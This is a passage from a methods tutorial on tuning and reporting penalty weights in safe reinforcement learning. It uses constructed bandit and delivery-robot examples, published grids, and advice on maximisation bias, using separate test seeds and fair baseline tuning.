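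Spoor and colleagues used the same correction, so the cost supplied about 9% of the push at λ = 0.1, the bottom of their grid, and about 91% at λ = 10, the top. The disadvantage is that λ is no longer a fixed penalty per collision, because the scaling changes as the agent learns. A report on a grid should therefore state the values of λ, the reward scale and any normalisation.

### A constructed bandit with a penalty

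A grid can look smooth even when every run is extreme. To illustrate this, we reuse the earlier commit-after-trial bandit, again with noise of 1 and 25 tries of each arm, but let one arm represent exploiting a loophole. That arm has an average reward of 1.0 before the penalty, and the intended arm has an average reward of 0.6. Each pull of the exploiting arm incurs a penalty of λ, and the agent commits to the arm with the higher average reward after the penalty.

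After the penalty, the intended arm is better by 0.6 − (1 − λ), or λ − 0.4. The chance that a run commits to it is therefore

P(intended arm) = Φ((λ − 0.4)√12.5).

The table gives the expected results after the agent has committed.

| λ | Chance of committing to the intended arm | Expected runs out of 30 on the intended arm | Mean exploitation rate | Mean task reward per step | Mean penalised reward per step |
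|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 2.4 | 92% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 7.2 | 76% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 15 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 22.8 | 24% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 27.6 | 8% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 29.5 | 2% | 0.61 | 0.59 |

As the penalty weight λ rises, the mean exploitation rate falls smoothly from 92% to 2%. Each agent exploits either on every step after the trial period or on none, so the mean falls because fewer agents exploit, not because each agent exploits a little less. If a rule allowed exploitation on at most 25% of steps, λ = 0.6 would satisfy it on average, but about a quarter of the agents would exploit on every step after the trial period.

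Runs split most evenly between the two arms at λ = 0.4, where the arms are worth the same after the penalty. Far from that point, nearly all runs choose the same arm. A large spread between runs in one part of a grid, with small spreads on either side, can therefore indicate that the best behaviour changes nearby.

The last column also shows that comparing penalised rewards can mislead. The penalised reward is highest at λ = 0, where 92% of agents exploit. It is lowest at λ = 0.6, then rises slightly as more agents avoid the penalty entirely.

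A trade-off plot of the means would be just as misleading. All six points would lie on a straight line between "always exploit, reward 1.0" and "never exploit, reward 0.6". No agent behaves like the points in the middle, but a designer might pick one as a reasonable compromise. A plot with a dot for every run would show two clusters at the ends of the line and nothing between them.

The results change smoothly across the grid because of noise in the trial period. With 100 tries of each arm instead of 25, the chance of committing to the intended arm would be 8% at λ = 0.2 and 92% at λ = 0.6, so the same grid would show a much steeper change. With perfect information, every agent would exploit when λ is below 0.4, and none would when it is above 0.4.

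Small samples can also hide the pattern. With three runs per cell, λ = 0.6 has a 13% chance of appearing to cause more exploitation than λ = 0.4.

### Abrupt changes and unreachable compromises

An abrupt change also appeared in SafeLife, a set of grid worlds based on the Game of Life, in which agents should finish a task without disturbing other patterns. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes training agents with different penalties for side effects. When the task was to remove patterns, small weights had little effect on performance or safety. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly and side effects soon fell to near zero, because the agents had stopped attempting the task.

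The transition was worse than in the constructed bandit. As the penalty weight increased, performance fell before safety improved, so agents trained with intermediate weights did badly on both. When the task was to create patterns, agents could achieve moderately high reward or few side effects, but not both. To make results comparable across the grid, each agent's combined score penalized side effects at the same rate, whatever weight the agent had trained with. All of these scores were negative, so an agent that did nothing would have scored higher.

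Sometimes a good compromise exists but is not optimal at any fixed weight. Suppose the delivery robot could also learn to drive carefully, earning 60 a day with 4 collisions. Careful driving beats slow driving only if λ is below 5, and beats fast driving only if λ is above about 6.7, so no weight makes it the best choice. If the company allowed up to five collisions a day, careful driving would be the best acceptable habit, but an optimal learner would not find it even with a finer grid.

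On a trade-off plot, careful driving lies below the straight line between fast and slow driving. Ramirez and colleagues explain that fixed penalties can miss any such point, and prove it for a simple mathematical problem. In that problem, the requirement has no effect on the solution when the weight is below 1. When the weight is above 1, the solution satisfies the requirement by far more than necessary and loses as much performance as possible. An imperfect learner might still stop at careful driving by accident, but a grid that shows no compromise does not prove that none exists.

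### Reading a published grid

In *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2026) report a grid of results for four penalty weights, with eight seeds per cell. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded experience. Their method trains a critic, a network that predicts future return, and penalises contradictions among its predictions, such as valuing an action at less than its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

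Here λ is the weight on a penalty for inconsistencies in the critic, not for bad behaviour by the agent. The penalty is part of the training objective, but the success rates do not include it, so the cells are comparable. The table gives the mean success rate and standard deviation across seeds, with 50 test episodes per run.

| Task | λ = 1 | λ = 2.5 | λ = 10 | λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze | 93.8 ± 2.7 | 92.5 ± 3.1 | 13.0 ± 26.2 | 0.2 ± 0.7 |
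| Scene | 71.5 ± 8.8 | 93.2 ± 3.2 | 10.2 ± 2.9 | 6.2 ± 5.0 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 59.5 ± 15.5 | 93.0 ± 7.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

With eight runs, the 95% t interval extends about 0.84 standard deviations on either side of the mean, so the puzzle result at λ = 1 is 59.5 ± 13. The t interval is unreliable in cells where the runs are very skewed.

On the ant maze, λ = 1 and λ = 2.5 form a plateau. Their means differ by about 1.3 points, and the interval for the difference extends about 3 points either side, so the data do not show which weight is better. On the other two tasks, performance spikes at λ = 2.5 and is much worse at both neighbouring weights. A plateau is reassuring because a small change in the reward scale or the task will probably do little harm. With a spike, the user needs to set λ carefully and perhaps test more values around it.

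The grid also leaves a large gap between 2.5 and 10. Success on every task collapses somewhere in that gap, but it could be at 3 or at 9, so 2.5 might be well inside a good range or close to its edge. Testing two or three more weights, such as 4 and 6, would help locate the edge more than running many more seeds at 25, where the method clearly fails.

### What 13.0 ± 26.2 reveals

The ant-maze result at λ = 10 needs closer reading, because its standard deviation is twice its mean. It fails the range check described earlier, since even one standard deviation below the mean is −13.2, an impossible success rate. On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible standard deviation for a mean of 13 is

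√(13 × 87) ≈ 33.6,

which would require 13% of runs to score 100 and the rest to score 0. The reported 26.2 is more than three-quarters of that maximum, so the scores must be either strongly skewed or split.

With 50 test episodes, each run's success rate is a multiple of 2%, and the eight rates must add up to 104% to give the mean of 13%. Whichever common formula was used for the standard deviation, one run must have scored between 74% and 82% and the other seven 26% or less, so the mean mostly reflects a single successful run.

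One successful run in eight is too few to establish that λ = 10 produces two groups, because that run could belong to a separate group or be the end of a long tail. The individual scores would show how far it was from the next best. Estimating how often training succeeds would take more seeds, since the 95% Wilson interval for one success in eight is 2% to 47%.

Other cells reveal even less about their runs. Yang and colleagues also varied the weight on a second penalty, which compares the critic's predictions with the rewards recorded over the next ten steps. On the ant maze, a weight of 2.5 gave 79.5 ± 26.2, the same standard deviation with a much higher mean. Two constructed sets of eight scores both match that result:

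- 12, 78, 84, 86, 92, 92, 94, 98
- 34, 36, 84, 90, 94, 98, 100, 100

In the first set, one run nearly failed and the other seven did well. In the second, two runs succeeded about a third of the time. These could be different problems with different remedies, but a reader cannot tell them apart from a table of means and standard deviations.

Each cell should give the number of successful and failed runs beside the mean. For the ant maze at λ = 10, "13.0; 1 of 8 runs above 50%" would be much clearer than "13.0 ± 26.2". With the counts, readers can also tell whether a lower mean in the next cell comes from more failed runs or from worse successful ones.

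### Range and spacing

Penalty weights are usually best spaced by a constant factor, as in 0.1, 1 and 10, rather than a constant difference. Changing the units of the reward multiplies all the weights needed to keep the same balance between reward and penalty by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. The right order of magnitude is often unknown at the start, and constant ratios cover a wide range with few values.

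If the best value is at the edge of the grid, the search may have stopped too soon. On the ant maze, the highest mean was at λ = 1, the smallest weight Yang and colleagues tested in that grid, so smaller weights might work as well or better. This matters less when choosing a single weight for all three tasks, because results on the other two were already worse at λ = 1 than at λ = 2.5.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and looked for the largest value up to which the mean return stayed above 75% of the return without a penalty. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, no weight passed. The paper used 0.3, which came closest and was the smallest value tested. Even 0.3 was therefore too strong by the paper's own rule, and the results don't show whether 0.1 or 0.03 would have passed.

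A wide range does not help if the useful weights fall between grid points. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, each roughly double the one before. The 14 smallest gave averages between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more, so none came within one percentage point of the target.

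The jump happened between weights of 1 and 2.15, and the researchers acknowledge that a finer search there might find a suitable value. The closest weight that met the requirement gave 74% accuracy, while a method that adjusted the weight during training met it with 84%. When two neighbouring cells differ sharply, testing values between them is usually more informative than testing values further out.

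### When two settings interact

A grid over λ holds every other setting fixed, so the best λ may depend on those settings. In SafeLife, the discount factor γ is a likely example. Agents in the pattern-creation task often destroyed their own new patterns by accident. With γ at 0.97, the reward for creating a pattern outweighed the later loss, but with γ close to 1 the two would cancel and the agents would have little reason to create anything. The same side-effect penalty could therefore change their behavior differently at different values of γ.

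Weights & Biases swept λ and γ together on a navigation task, expecting that a larger γ might help agents find distant exits. But γ had only a weak effect on the overall score, and λ mattered much more. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but these remained substantial at every weight. No combination of settings reliably taught agents to take the safest route, which led through robust patterns and around fragile ones. The sweep was a sensible way to look for an interaction between λ and γ, but it is therefore weak evidence of one.

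The two penalties in Yang and colleagues' method interact much more clearly. With the ten-step penalty at its usual weight of 1, the best weight for the consistency penalty on the ant maze was between 1 and 2.5. Without the ten-step penalty, the critic's average prediction fell to about −5.9 million at a consistency weight of 2.5, although no return on this task can be below −200. Success stayed under 5% even when the researchers raised the consistency weight to 2,500.

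On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the consistency weight that looked best depended on whether the ten-step penalty was on. A weight of 2.5 gave 89.8% success with the penalty but 8.5% without it, and raising the weight to 1,000 without the penalty increased success to 66.0%. Someone who tuned the consistency weight before adding the ten-step penalty could easily have started from 1,000 and missed the better combination. When two settings affect the same part of training, a small grid with three values of each is a reasonable check.

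### Measuring sensitivity across tasks

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a single number for how much an algorithm depends on tuning for each task:

sensitivity = average score with the best setting for each task − average score with the best single setting for all tasks.

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so each task's returns are first rescaled to put the 5th percentile of all observed results on that task at 0 and the 95th at 1. A sensitivity of 0 means that using one setting for all tasks works as well as tuning separately for each task.

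One study tested PPO and six variants on five simulated robot tasks. It tried five values for each of four settings, which gave 625 combinations per version, and ran every combination 200 times on every task. Three ways of normalising PPO's learning signal improved the tuned score, but all three also increased sensitivity to the settings. Part of the apparent improvement was therefore available only to users who tuned each task separately.

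The success rates in Yang and colleagues' first grid already share a scale, so they can be averaged directly. Using the best weight for each task gives an average of (93.8 + 93.2 + 93.0) / 3, or about 93.3. The best single weight, 2.5, gives 92.9. The sensitivity is therefore only 0.4 points, which shows that these tasks do not need different weights. The choice of a shared weight still matters, because raising λ from 2.5 to 10 reduces the average to 7.7.

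The sensitivity also depends on which values the researcher tests. If the grid had left out 2.5, λ = 1 would have been best on all three tasks and the sensitivity would have been exactly 0, but the average success rate would have been 74.9, about 18 points lower. Adkins and colleagues warn that the spacing of the grid, the choice of tasks and the method of rescaling scores all affect the result. Adding easy tasks on which every setting works can make an algorithm look less sensitive.

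Their treatment of failed runs would be risky for a method with split results. They excluded any combination that diverged in more than 10% of runs, and averaged the others over only the runs that did not diverge. A setting that fails 8% of the time would therefore score the same as one that never fails, if the successful runs of both are equally good. The number of runs that diverged belongs in each cell of a grid of penalty weights, next to the task score and the rate of unwanted behaviour.

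## How to choose a penalty weight and report the choice

If a researcher tries several penalty weights, recommends the one with the highest mean score and reports that mean, the figure will usually be too high, because a weight can come first by being better or by having lucky runs.

### Why the best cell looks better than it is

Suppose eight penalty weights work equally well, and each behaves like Method A in the constructed example, with a true mean of 58. With 30 runs per weight, the observed mean for weight i is

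x̄ᵢ = 58 + 7.28 × Zᵢ,

where 7.28 is the standard error and Zᵢ is a random error that roughly follows a standard bell curve. Each Z averages zero, but the largest of eight averages 1.42. The highest of the eight means is therefore about 58 + 1.42 × 7.28, or 68, on average. It overstates the truth by about 10 points.

| Equally good weights tried | Average of the largest Z | Overstatement, Method A's spread | Overstatement, Method B's spread |
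|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 6.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 13.6 | 2.1 |

The bias is proportional to the standard error, so it is much larger for split results. It also grows as the number of runs falls. With three runs per weight, there is an 86% chance that at least one of the eight weights succeeds in all three and has a mean of 90. The highest of the eight means is 86 on average, which is 28 points too high.

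A confidence interval around the best mean does not correct the bias from selecting the weight with that mean. With 30 runs per weight, the usual 95% interval for the selected weight lies entirely above its true mean in about 30% of such grids.

Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias. In general,

E[highest observed mean] ≥ highest true mean.

A researcher can raise the reported score by trying more settings, without improving the algorithm. If the algorithm is a baseline, this bias makes new methods look worse than they should in comparison.

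Choosing the weight with the highest mean also favours weights with split results. Suppose four weights give results like Method A's and four give results like Method B's, whose true mean is 2 points higher. With 30 runs per weight, one of the first four will have the highest observed mean about 79% of the time, because their observed means vary far more.

Even when the weights differ in true performance, the best one may not rank first. If one of eight weights with Method A's spread has a true mean 5 points above the others, it ranks first only about 29% of the time.

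### Choosing on some runs and reporting others

The remedy is to use separate runs for choosing and reporting. Tuning runs serve to choose the weight, and test runs are new runs that measure how well the chosen weight works. Patterson and colleagues recommend a two-stage workflow of this kind as a reasonable starting point. For a penalty weight, it could go as follows:

1. Write down the weights to try, the number of tuning runs, the scores to record and the rule for choosing, including how to break ties.
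2. Train the tuning runs and apply the rule. If the chosen weight is at the edge of the grid, add weights beyond it and apply the rule again.
3. Train the chosen configuration again with new seeds.
4. Report the chosen weight's performance from these test runs only.
5. Give the baseline the same number of settings, tuning runs and test runs.

The luck that helped a weight win in tuning does not carry over to new seeds. Suppose all eight weights have a true success rate of 60%, and each gets ten tuning runs. The highest-scoring weight will average about eight successes, or 80%. In 30 test runs on new seeds, it will average 18 successes, or 60%.

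The researcher can stop tuning runs early for obviously poor penalty weights, because the reported result does not come from those runs. But if the researcher switches to the second-best weight after seeing disappointing test runs, those test runs have become tuning runs, and the new weight must be tested on another set of seeds.

In *RLDISCOVER*, for example, a search produced many candidate learning algorithms, and the researchers recognised that the winners' selection scores would be too high. When they evaluated the winners again, the scores were lower on seven of nine tasks and higher on the other two. The drops were small, between 0.001 and 0.071 on the paper's fitness scale, but the new results were the right ones to report.

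The tuning runs use a lot of computation but do not contribute to the final estimate. The test runs use only the chosen weight, so even a narrow interval from 100 of them does not show whether another weight would have been better.

To include the uncertainty about the choice, a researcher could repeat the whole procedure many times with new seeds and see how much the result varies. This would take a lot of computation, so Patterson and colleagues suggest using the bootstrap, which needs less. For each setting, a computer resamples the existing runs and calculates a mean. It then records the highest mean across all settings and repeats the process.

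This gives a sense of the spread, but taking the highest resampled mean brings back the bias. In the example with eight equal weights, that mean includes both the original sampling error and a second error from resampling, so it would be about 15 points too high on average. It would be better to choose the weight from each resample and score it on the runs left out of that resample, usually about 11 of 30.

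### Settings that work only on the tuning seeds

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured the gap in performance between tuning seeds and test seeds. One task was Acrobot, in which an agent swings a two-part arm up to a target height. They tuned up to 11 settings of PPO with several search tools, including random search and DEHB, which tries many combinations of settings in short runs and continues with the most promising. The table gives average costs, so lower is better.

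| Seeds used to judge each setting | DEHB, tuning | DEHB, test | Random search, tuning | Random search, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

With one to five tuning seeds, the settings found by DEHB did about five or six times worse on new seeds than on the tuning seeds. The gap was much smaller for random search. Using more tuning seeds did not reliably help, but results varied too much between searches to conclude from the table that it did harm.

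Eimer and colleagues also found that some of the best individual runs came from unstable settings with poor typical performance. A search that judges each setting by one run can easily choose such a setting. Seeds tended to differ most at settings with middling average performance, as in the constructed bandit.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* found that, across all the settings it tested, the choice of setting affected performance more than the seed did. Among the top quarter of settings, however, setting and seed contributed about equally to the variation, so the order of the leading settings could depend heavily on the seeds.

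Evidence from supervised learning is more reassuring. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on image, signal and language tasks. They compared choosing settings on a separate validation set with choosing them on the test set, the supervised counterpart of reporting the tuning runs. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy, but often only slightly, and the ranking of models barely changed when the researchers treated every model the same way.

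Equal tuning does not guarantee a fair comparison between Methods A and B. If a researcher tries eight equally good weights for each method and reports the result for the best-scoring weight, the reported scores will average about 68 for Method A and 62 for Method B, although the true means are 58 and 60. The ranking reverses because selecting the best result inflates the score much more for Method A, whose results are split. Both methods need fresh test runs as well as equal tuning.

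### Tuning the baseline

Researchers usually know their new method much better than the competing methods and spend longer getting it to work. Patterson and colleagues show how this can make a comparison misleading, using two similar algorithms, DQN and DeepQ, on Lunar Lander. DeepQ looked far better than DQN with settings tuned for another task. DQN performed much better after they tuned it for Lunar Lander.

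They recommend trying at least as many hyperparameter combinations for the baseline as for the new method. If the baseline has one hyperparameter and the new method has two, six values for the baseline match three values of one new hyperparameter combined with two of the other. Trying 30 combinations for the new method and six for the baseline would give the new method more chances to score well by luck.

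Trying the same number of penalty weights for each method is only a minimum. Six values spread over a useful range make a better search than six bunched together where the baseline fails. Eimer and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the search range, tuning budget and seeds as well as the final settings.

### How often few-run tuning gets the order wrong

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, tested how reliable conclusions are after tuning. They ran four algorithms on six small tasks, with 250 runs per setting, and treated the resulting ranking as correct. They drew smaller samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers. The table shows how often a simulated paper ranked the algorithms incorrectly.

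| Task | 3 runs per setting | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

The column headings give the number of runs per setting in the simulated papers, not the total number of runs or the size of the 250-run reference. The two deep-learning algorithms had 48 settings each, so even the first column represents 144 runs per algorithm on each task. An order counts as wrong if any two algorithms are swapped, so the chance of getting one particular pair wrong is lower.

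The figures in the last column may be too optimistic. The runs in the simulated papers came from the same data that defined the correct order, so the figures leave out any error in that order. The stated amount of computing also covers only the tuning runs, which suggests that the rankings used no fresh test runs.

The benchmark's proposed alternative is to choose one setting per algorithm for all six tasks. Three tuning runs per setting and task, followed by 250 test runs of each chosen setting, were enough to rank the algorithms correctly overall in all 10,000 simulations. This is partly because averaging over six tasks reduces noise, and partly because ranking algorithms overall is easier than ranking them on each task. The order on individual tasks was less consistent.

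When settings were chosen on only two of the six tasks, the ranking of the algorithms varied greatly depending on which two were used, even with 100 runs per setting. A penalty weight chosen on two convenient tasks may therefore work poorly on the rest of a benchmark.

The 250 runs also show that a setting can change how the scores are distributed. With default settings on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, about 70% of DQN runs scored around 20 and the rest around 250. The best step size depended on the summary statistic. A step size of about 0.002 gave the highest mean, 0.001 the best top results and 0.008 the best worst-case results.

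At every step size shown, DQN's runs on Puddle World formed two groups, around −600 and −200. Smaller step sizes raised the mean by putting more runs in the better group, but they did not improve the best performance.

### Four rules for choosing a weight

Different summaries can rank the penalty weights differently, so the researcher has to choose the selection rule before seeing the results. The grid below shows invented results for a delivery robot, with 30 tuning runs at each of four weights. A run's score is the number of parcels the trained robot delivers per day, and the run succeeds if the score is at least 70. It breaks the safety limit if the robot averages more than two collisions a day.

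| λ | Scores | Mean | Successful runs | 5th percentile | Runs over the collision limit | 95% upper bound on that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 at 100, 9 at 30 | 79 | 70% | 30 | 6 | 36% |
| 2 | 27 at 75, 3 at 10 | 68.5 | 90% | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 30 at 60 | 60 | 0% | 60 | 1 | 15% |
| 8 | 20 at 55, 10 at 40 | 50 | 0% | 40 | 0 | 9.5% |

Each of four reasonable rules leads to a different weight:

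- **Highest mean:** λ = 1. This suits a company that will train many robots and cares about total deliveries, but it ignores collisions and is vulnerable to lucky split results.
- **Highest success fraction:** λ = 2. This suits someone who needs one robot that delivers at least 70 parcels. If the pass mark were 80, the choice would change to λ = 1.
- **Best 5th percentile:** λ = 4. This protects against very poor robots, but it rests on very few runs.
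- **Smallest λ with an upper bound below the limit:** λ = 8, if the company wants to be 95% confident that no more than 10% of training runs would break the collision limit. Choosing the smallest acceptable weight avoids a stronger penalty than necessary.

The last rule puts safety first, but it needs enough runs. With ten runs, the upper bound would be far above 10% even with no violations, so no weight could pass. With 30 runs, a single violation would make a weight fail.

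Testing more weights also raises the chance that an unsafe one passes. A weight at which exactly 10% of runs break the limit has a 4% chance of passing with no violations in 30 runs. With eight such weights, the chance that at least one passes is 29%. The researcher can avoid this by starting with the largest λ, moving down while each weight passes, and stopping at the first failure. The chance of accepting any weight at which 10% or more of runs break the limit then stays below 5%.

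### An average limit can hide constant violations

The safety rule above counts runs that break the limit. A rule based on the average violation rate can accept a weight at which some agents violate constantly, as in the constructed bandit. Using an upper confidence bound on the average can still accept such a weight once there are enough runs. Suppose the limit is violations in 25% of episodes, and 24 of 30 agents never commit one while the other six do so in every episode. The average is 20%, but its one-sided 95% upper bound is about 33%, so the rule rejects the weight. With 300 runs and the same 20% failure rate, the bound falls to about 24%, and the rule accepts the weight although a fifth of the agents still violate in every episode.

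An average limit suits harms that add up across agents, such as total energy use. If every agent has to be safe, the researcher should set a limit for each run and put an upper bound on the share of runs that exceed it.

### Carrying a chosen weight to another method

A penalty weight that works with one algorithm may work badly with another, because the weight is part of the reward the agent learns from. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a small grid world. The agent has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners.

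They tried 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, training ten agents for each combination of reward function and group of settings. They judged every agent by the number of time steps on which it was not hungry, whatever reward it had trained with. For one reward function, the mean total of such steps over training was about 5,000 to 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, but about 87,000 to 102,000 with 0.8 (90% bounds from 1,000 further trials).

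They also ranked the reward functions under each discount factor and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12. For 107 reward functions tested across four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

Noise probably caused some of the disagreement, since ten agents give an imprecise mean and many reward functions may be almost equally good. The 1,000-trial retests show that some differences were real. All the experiments used one simple grid world, so they show that the problem can be severe but not how common it is elsewhere.

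Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to design a reward, choose an algorithm and train an agent. The researchers could assess 22 participants' results for overfitting. With at least one standard algorithm, the reward function that 15 of these participants submitted did much worse than another they had tried.

One recommendation is to define the reward twice, once to state the real task and once to help a particular algorithm learn. The penalty weight λ can be treated the same way. If a collision costs a company as much as five deliveries earn, the evaluation should use that penalty for every method. The λ used in training is a setting that should be allowed to differ between methods, because training them all with the λ that suits one method gives that method an advantage.

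The same penalty weight λ can have different effects in two versions of the same algorithm. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models by comparing several attempts at a task, rescales reward and cost separately before combining them. A simpler version subtracts the penalty from the reward and then rescales the result. The two versions need different values of λ to strike the same balance between reward and cost. The conversion between those values changes whenever the spread of rewards or costs changes, so no fixed λ in one version matches a fixed λ in the other throughout training.

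An alternative is to adjust λ to each task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* starts with λ at zero, raises it after an episode that exceeds the cost budget and lowers it after one that stays under budget. The researchers still have to set a maximum λ, which they choose on training tasks by a fixed rule. Agents with this adjustment had lower average cost in all five environments than the same kind of agent without it, but they also had lower average final return in four, so the trade-off between reward and cost remains.

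### When the search range decides the winner

Two honest researchers can tune the same methods and reach opposite conclusions because they searched different ranges. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) call this hyperparameter deception in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*. They compared SGD and Adam, two standard procedures for adjusting a network's weights, on an image-classification task. SGD did better when they tuned only the learning rate, but the two performed about equally well when they also tuned a constant in Adam that researchers often leave at its default. More runs would not have resolved the disagreement, because the confidence intervals from each search supported that search's conclusion.

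Their formal definition imagines an adversary who can choose the search ranges, run any number of searches within a time limit t, and hide some of the results. Let p be a claim such as "SGD is better than Adam". A way of drawing conclusions is protected if the adversary cannot lead a researcher to believe p with one set of searches and not-p with another:

not (possible within t to conclude p, and possible within t to conclude not-p).

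A cautious researcher can guarantee this by accepting p only if the results support it and no search within the time limit could have supported not-p. The adversary cannot mislead this researcher in both directions, because that would require a search that supports not-p, and the researcher accepts p only if no such search exists.

Checking every possible search is impractical, so Cooper and colleagues propose a version based on random search. The researcher tries many random settings, divides them into groups and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. In practice, they required only a large majority of repeated subsamples to support the conclusion. About 79% of subsamples supported the conclusion that SGD was not better than Adam, which was enough with a 75% threshold, but with an 80% threshold they drew no conclusion.

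Conclusions covered by the guarantee are consistent but can still be false, and the guarantee holds only if the differences between search ranges stay within a limit. For a penalty weight, a simple check is to repeat the choice after dropping every other value from the grid, or after removing the values at each end. If this changes which method does better, the conclusion depends on the grid, and researchers should report that.

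### Showing the whole grid

Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting only the performance at the best settings for each task. Reporting the full grid lets readers see whether the chosen λ lies on a plateau or a narrow spike. Readers with a different collision limit can find a weight that suits them, and they can check whether the baseline failed at every value or only at the one its users would avoid.

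However, a grid does not remove selection bias. A reader who picks the highest-scoring of eight equally good weights will overestimate its performance, just as the researchers would have.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Thirty runs at each of eight weights take 240 runs per method. Ten tuning runs at each weight, followed by 30 test runs at the chosen weight, take 110. Including one baseline doubles these totals to 480 and 220.

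A good compromise is to publish the whole grid of tuning runs, clearly labelled, and report the chosen weight's test runs separately. Each cell should show the mean, the success count and the number of runs that broke the limit. If there is enough compute, test runs at the two neighbouring weights would also help show how much a small error in λ would matter.

### A sample results paragraph

The following constructed report compares two methods with the same results as Methods A and B:

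> We tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 for each method, with ten tuning runs per weight. Before training, we defined success as a score of at least 40 and decided to choose the weight with the most successful runs, taking the smallest in a tie. For Method A this was λ = 3, with eight successes in ten. Of 30 test runs with new seeds, 18 succeeded (60%; 95% Wilson interval 42% to 75%). Successful runs scored 90 and failed runs scored 10. Four of the 30 exceeded the limit of two collisions a day (13%; 5% to 30%). For Method B, the same procedure gave λ = 1. All 30 test runs succeeded (89% to 100%), with scores between 45 and 75, and none exceeded the collision limit (0% to 11%). The appendix shows every tuning and test run.
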